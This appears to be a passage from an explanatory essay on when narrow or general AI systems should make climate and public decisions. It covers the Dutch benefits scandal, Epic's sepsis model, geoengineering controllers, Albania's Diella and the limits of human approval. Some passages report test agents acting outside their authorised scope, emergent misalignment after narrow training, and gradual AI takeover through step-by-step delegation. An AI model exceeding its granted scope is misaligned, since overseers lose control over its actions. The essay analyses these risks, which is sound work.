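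Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that this kind of damage is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than others. None of the training schedules they tried clearly reduced the harm elsewhere while teaching the narrow behaviour equally well. A model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly, which may help testers choose better questions. A company that trains a chatbot on its own flood reports shouldn't expect it to turn hostile, because Betley's team used deliberately harmful examples, but the company should still test the chatbot on topics other than floods.

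### What the events of 2026 change

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that, in 2026, agents they had given bounded test tasks acted outside their authorised scope. This is a serious problem for any plan to make a general model safe just by giving it a small job. The model keeps all its other abilities while it does the job, so safety depends on how well the boundary works.

A written instruction to stay within the task is a weak boundary, because it works only if the model follows it. Restrictions enforced by separate software are stronger, but somebody has to design them for the most capable model they will ever have to restrict. If California's grid operator moved its outage tool to a newer language model, it would need to recheck both whether the summaries were accurate and what the tool could access.

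These concerns don't apply to a weather model or to the model that predicts contrails. Each turns one set of numbers into another and has no other abilities to restrict. Their failures come from bad data, unfamiliar conditions and the people who use the results.

### Narrow systems that harmed people

A narrow system's failures can still be terrible. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's risk score. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications, but was not told why they had scored so high.

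The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious mistakes. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, in some cases because of a missing signature. Families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The model was narrow by any definition and never went outside its task, and a person reviewed the cases it selected. It wasn't the only cause of the harm. Staff also picked out families without it, and under a harsh reading of the law, parents had to repay the full benefit after a small error. The model is the kind of system that Relins and Birks say people can check. An analyst could have compared its mistakes for citizens and foreigners, but nobody with the power to stop the model did so in time.

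A hospital model shows how a narrow system can simply be bad at its job. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic that estimated each patient's risk. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021:

| Measure | Result |
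|---|---|
| Stays in which the patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays in which the model gave an alert | 6,971 |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33%) |
| Alerts that were for sepsis | 12% |

Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the cases, and doctors would have had to investigate about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. The company objected that hospitals should adjust the alert threshold to their own patients, and it later revised the model.

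The model's intended purpose was clear, and the hospital used it for that purpose. The problem was that many hospitals bought the model before anyone independent had measured how well it worked. Its narrow task made that measurement possible, and Wong's team did it, but limiting a system's scope doesn't help patients until someone takes the measurement.

### When narrow systems interact

Route-finding apps are an example of tools that are harmless individually. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes.

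An app now finds a back street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. Any one driver can save time by using both narrow roads, so the app recommends this route to everyone. All 4,000 cars then use both narrow roads, each of which takes 40 minutes, so the journey takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85. Although the app gives every driver the fastest route available, everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles accuse real apps of causing it.

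Trading programs can interact much faster. On 6 May 2010 an American investment firm used a simple program to sell a large number of share-index contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Share prices fell several per cent within minutes. They began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

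The five-second pause worked because it applied to the whole market. Limiting each program to its task wouldn't have helped, since every program was already doing its task. Power grids need similar rules. If a million car chargers all start at midnight when electricity gets cheaper, demand jumps suddenly, so Britain requires new home chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes. The rule is cheap to implement, and nobody has to predict what each charger will do.

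Language-model agents can interact in less predictable ways, because they pass each other information as well as prices. In an example from IMDA, one agent invents an inventory figure, and other agents then order far too many goods or too few. Replacing one general agent with several narrow ones therefore removes some risks and adds others.

### What it costs to hold a useful system back

Limits can also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars would have about eight crashes that injure pedestrians for every 100 that human drivers have on the same kind of road. A city that keeps the cars out because of what Cruise did would be accepting the other 92 crashes, unless it finds another way to make its drivers safer.

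General-purpose systems have also produced useful results. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by the most capable systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, suggestions for new uses of existing drugs, and draft repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would have prevented most of this. The list includes no large cut in emissions, and Genewein and colleagues say that even superintelligence might not restore the climate to its preindustrial state.

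Limiting an AI system's authority would give up much less of its benefit than banning it. A model that writes a proof needs access only to a program that checks it, and a doctor can judge a suggested drug before any patient takes it. Limits give up the most when the benefit comes from acting quickly.

Suppose a grid company has 1,200 wind and solar projects waiting for permission to connect, and its engineers can review 100 a month. The average project waits about six months. If a language model prepares each case and the engineers check it, they might review 200 a month, which would cut the average wait to three months. If each project would avoid 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, refusing to use the model at all would add about 6 million tonnes of emissions.

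Letting the model approve projects instantly, with no engineer involved, would save another three months and 6 million tonnes. These figures are invented, and they assume that the projects are otherwise ready to build. But they illustrate what the company would give up by keeping the engineers, and why it would be tempted to remove them as soon as the model had worked well for a year.

A mistake on a large wind farm could destabilise the grid for a whole region, so it may be worth having an engineer spend three months on it. If something went wrong with solar panels on a single roof, an engineer could disconnect them the next morning. The company could start by letting the model approve only single-roof panels, and count its errors before considering anything bigger.

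## Who should decide when an AI proposes or carries out policy?

The grid company can decide how many approvals to hand to a language model because the law already makes it responsible for connecting wind farms. Nobody has that kind of responsibility for the world's climate. An AI system might forecast the effects of every climate policy better than any person, but that wouldn't give the system, or the company running it, the right to choose one.

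The philosopher David Estlund asks experts who want to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon usually knows better than her patient which operation will work, but she still needs his consent. Even if tests show that an AI system is competent, its right to decide depends on who gave it the authority and whether they can take it back.

### Why a perfect forecast wouldn't be enough

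Climate policy divides losses among countries, industries and generations, which is partly why it is a wicked problem. Suppose an AI system could predict exactly how much each group would lose under three policies, all of which eventually led to the same temperature. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Coal regions | Other people alive today | People born later | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
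| Close coal plants quickly | 35 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Raise a carbon tax slowly | 12 | 26 | 27 | 65 |
| Wait, and pay for carbon removal later | 5 | 10 | 55 | 70 |

A government that wants the smallest total loss would close the coal plants. One that wants to spare every group a very large loss would choose the tax, under which no group loses more than 27. If a third government counts later losses at half their value, because it expects later generations to be richer, the totals become 52.5, 51.5 and 42.5, and it would wait. All three governments use the same forecasts, so a better forecaster wouldn't help them agree.

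These choices are easy to miss when they are built into a number. American officials use the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. The first Trump administration estimated it at $1 to $7. The Biden administration started at $51, and the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190 in 2023. Newer research explains part of the increase to $190, but the Trump figures were low mainly because officials counted only damage inside the United States and gave future damage less weight. An AI system asked for the social cost of carbon would have to make both choices itself or copy someone else's.

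### The case for an impartial machine

Elected governments set a low standard for an AI system to meet. People in other countries and people not yet born can't vote in a country's elections, though its climate policy may affect them most. A politician who faces an election in two years has a reason to postpone costs until after it. Some officials take bribes. An AI system that gave a Bangladeshi farmer's interests the same weight as an Ohio swing voter's might well produce a fairer policy than a legislature would.

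Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has made this argument about public contracts. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and doesn't fear reprisals, which matters in "a country of cousins". An article in Kosovo 2.0 says an AI system could also compare thousands of bids in minutes and find hidden connections between companies.

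But a system can apply a rule to everyone alike and still be unfair, if the rule is unfair. The Dutch benefits model, for example, raised every non-citizen's risk score. And before a climate system could run, somebody would have to decide whether to weigh the farmer and the voter equally, which is one of the most disputed decisions in climate politics.

The argument better supports limited delegation. Democracies already give power to unelected experts when they expect politicians to misuse it. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. Parliament can change this arrangement at any time. An AI system could choose the interest rate on the same terms, although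 a person would still have to take responsibility for the letter.

### A thermostat for the planet

Scientists have studied a system that would do the Bank's kind of job for the world's temperature. It would control how much sulphur dioxide people inject into the stratosphere to form reflective particles. Nobody is doing this on a large scale, but in climate models a short program decides how much to inject:

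1. The researchers choose a target, such as 1.5°C above the preindustrial temperature.
2. At the end of each simulated year, the program subtracts the target from the actual temperature. The result is the error.
3. The program uses the errors so far to calculate next year's injection.
4. The climate model simulates another year with that amount, and the program starts again from step 2.

The calculation in step 3 is usually some version of this:

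injection = planned amount + a × (this year's error) + b × (sum of all errors so far)

The planned amount is an advance estimate of the sulphur dioxide needed to offset rising greenhouse gases. The second term responds to this year's miss, and the third to misses that persist. If the particles cool the planet less than expected, the misses add up, and the program keeps increasing the injection until the target is met.

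Suppose the planned amount is 8 million tonnes, a is 10 and b is 5. If the temperature is 0.1°C too high this year and the errors so far add up to 0.3, next year's injection is 8 + 1 + 1.5 = 10.5 million tonnes.

In 2017 Ben Kravitz and colleagues gave such a controller three temperature targets: the global average, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It adjusted injections at four latitudes. In a later set of 20 simulations, a controller of this kind kept all three close to their 2020 levels for the rest of the century while greenhouse gases rose steeply. By the end it was injecting about 50 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly three times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991.

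Technically, few tasks are narrower than the controller's. It takes a few temperatures as input and outputs a few amounts, and anyone can measure its error. It doesn't need machine learning, though a learned forecast could improve the planned amount. It would be exemplary by most of the standards people use to defend narrow systems.

But somebody has to choose the target. A northern country with frozen ports may prefer a warmer world than an island close to flooding would. People care about rain as much as temperature. In 2013 Jim Haywood and colleagues simulated injections in one hemisphere at a time. Northern injections caused drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and southern ones brought it more rain. A controller with only a global temperature target could cause either outcome with the same temperature error. Kravitz's second target makes such rainfall changes less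 likely, but the researchers chose that target, and none of their three targets was rainfall.

Suppose the monsoon fails in the sixth year of particle injections. The affected governments blame the injections, and the operators reply that the monsoon has failed before. Nobody can rerun the year without the particles to find out who is right, and no treaty specifies who would have to pay.

Countries are a long way from agreeing on any of this, so the controller would have no equivalent of the chancellor to set its target and receive its letters. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which then announced a ban. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments couldn't even agree to set up a group of experts to study the subject.

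The injection programme would also be hard to end quickly, because a sudden stop would bring back the warming it had masked within years. People who came to dislike it after three decades would have to phase it out slowly. Consent therefore matters most before the first injection. Asking an official to approve each year's amount would add little, since that amount follows almost entirely from a target set long before.

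### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving an AI system a political title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a chatbot on the government's services website, would join his cabinet. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that Diella was to manage and award all public tenders, and that the government gave no details of human oversight. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's note, says Diella's job is to assess each bid independently. Rama promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption.

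Diella's record at the time was modest. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information agency, AKSHI, had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By mid-2025, Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, though the website's existing software produced them.

Fourteen months after the announcement, Diella doesn't appear to have awarded a single contract. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Rama was talking about a system that would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government still hadn't fully explained how. He presented a new centralised procurement system on 17 November, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement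 model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork in the new system, and that Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect documents for every bid.

Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he now says the process won't be closed off on Diella's screen and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand. This plan is much more sensible than the original, and much closer to bounded deployment than to making an AI a minister.

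The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times (2025), so it is clear who formally answers for it. But a prime minister can't examine every bid, and a company that loses a contract unfairly needs somebody who can explain that decision. An opposition MP argues that AI can assist officials but can't take over an institution's legal responsibility (quoted in a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網, *解鎖地圖外的國度／「演算法不會收賄」阿爾巴尼亞首創AI部長打貪為何失靈？*).

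AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, and have charged the director and deputy director, though IntelliNews reports that none of the accused had been indicted by August. The suspect tenders don't include Diella's development, and the allegations don't show that anyone tampered with it. But they do expose the weak point in Rama's argument, which is that software that can't take bribes still depends on people who could take them when they write its instructions and choose its data.

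Diella's move from website assistant to minister has also led to a lawsuit over permission. The actress Anila Bisha agreed to lend her face and voice to the assistant, but says she never agreed to their use for a minister and is suing for €1 million. The government denies misusing her likeness. Ta Nea reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead.

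### Helping people agree without deciding for them

AI can also help a group of people reach a decision of their own. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Science in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that political authority should rest on free and reasoned discussion. It works in rounds:

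1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The language model uses the criticisms to draft new statements, the system picks a winner in the same way, and the members give their verdict.

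The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, a member of each group also wrote statements for it, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms real weight while keeping to the majority's position. An online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

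The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56% doesn't show that the machine mediates better than a professional. The machine also didn't check facts, and a group can agree on something false. The group members had little to lose, and five strangers who discuss coal for an hour may find common ground more easily than a miner and the owner of a flooded house.

Later projects involved people with more at stake. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation about their area's future. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. In a project that Andrew Konya and colleagues published in 2025, over 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used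 similar methods to write joint statements, and at least 84% of the participants on both sides supported each one. Both groups chose to take part, and peacebuilders are unusually willing to agree. Neither project had a comparison group that did the same work without AI.

None of these systems had any authority, which is much of their appeal. The third step, in which a model predicts how people would vote, needs watching. If the predictions become very accurate, a government in a hurry could consult the model instead of the people. The result might be the same as a vote, but the people would not have agreed to it.

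### Does human approval catch mistakes?

Most proposals for AI in government include a person who approves the output. Relins and Birks doubted that a police officer could properly approve a language model's analysis without redoing it. Experiments with simpler systems also give reason for doubt.

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor the gauges of a simulated aircraft, and gave some of them a program that pointed out most of the important events. Students with the program noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

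Expertise helps, but less than one would hope. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
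| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose a language model recommends 1,000 grid connections, and 20 of them are dangerous. An engineer who did as well as the most experienced radiologists would stop about nine of those 20 and approve the other 11.

People are better at judging a system's output when they have information the system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a risk score for each family. For a time, a fault made the program display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, and they had the authority to overrule it.

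In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. People tended to improve the result when they were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better. So as a system improves, a supervisor becomes less useful for catching its mistakes. This is a serious objection to having a person approve every electricity forecast. It is a weaker objection to having a minister approve a carbon tax, because one reason to give ministers that role is that voters can remove them.

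Human approval can do harm if it only looks like a safeguard. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly couldn't provide the oversight required. The requirement still made flawed tools seem acceptable, and it left the official overseeing them to take the blame. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool.

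The grid company could do that by slipping a few dangerous applications into each month's batch and publishing the share its engineers stopped. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. The company could also have its engineers write down their own view before they see the model's output. None of this would help much if the engineers had ten minutes per case and a manager who counted refusals against them.

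Rama expects losing bidders to want to check every page under his new plan for procurement. This is an advantage, because a company that has just lost a contract is more motivated to find a mistake than an official is. Coal towns and farmers could check a climate plan in the same way if the government published its data and assumptions and gave them money to hire experts.

The form of the advice also matters to a minister. If an AI system recommends closing the coal plants because that has the smallest total loss, a minister who approves the recommendation also accepts, perhaps without noticing, the rule that total loss should be minimized. If the system instead shows all three policies and who would lose under each, the minister has to choose, and can later explain the choice to the people who lost.

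### Who gets a vote on AI itself?

The question of who should decide also applies to how much AI to build and what to use it for. In his reply to Schmidt's bet, Marcus wrote, "Society has to have a vote here," but he didn't say what form the vote should take. A referendum in one country would leave out most of the people affected by AI's emissions, but legislatures can at least set conditions on data centres and demand the figures that companies don't publish.

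Some industry leaders now say people should stay in charge. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wants technology that gives all people more control over their lives, and he rejects the industry's view that superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only open problem. He thinks avoiding a handover will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

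Wang expects AI to outperform the best people in nearly every field, so his objection doesn't depend on AI being incompetent. But he gives few details. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path. In a follow-up post, Wang cited Meta's delay of its Muse model and Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. Meta would give up little by spending its computing power that way, because it makes its money from customers.

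Estlund's question applies as much to the people who build AI as to the AI itself. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's essay but noted that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams, is to stop training new frontier models immediately, negotiate a deal with China, and let democratic governments set the agenda instead of the industry. An opinion piece on ITWeb similarly argues that technology companies' expertise is relevant to policy but doesn't entitle them to set its terms.

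An AI can also take over gradually, without any single decision that somebody could refuse. If the grid company stopped requiring its engineers to approve one more kind of decision each year, every step could be reasonable, but no one would have voted on the result. Laws could make this drift easier to stop by giving each delegation an end date, so that the company would have to apply again and show how the system had performed.
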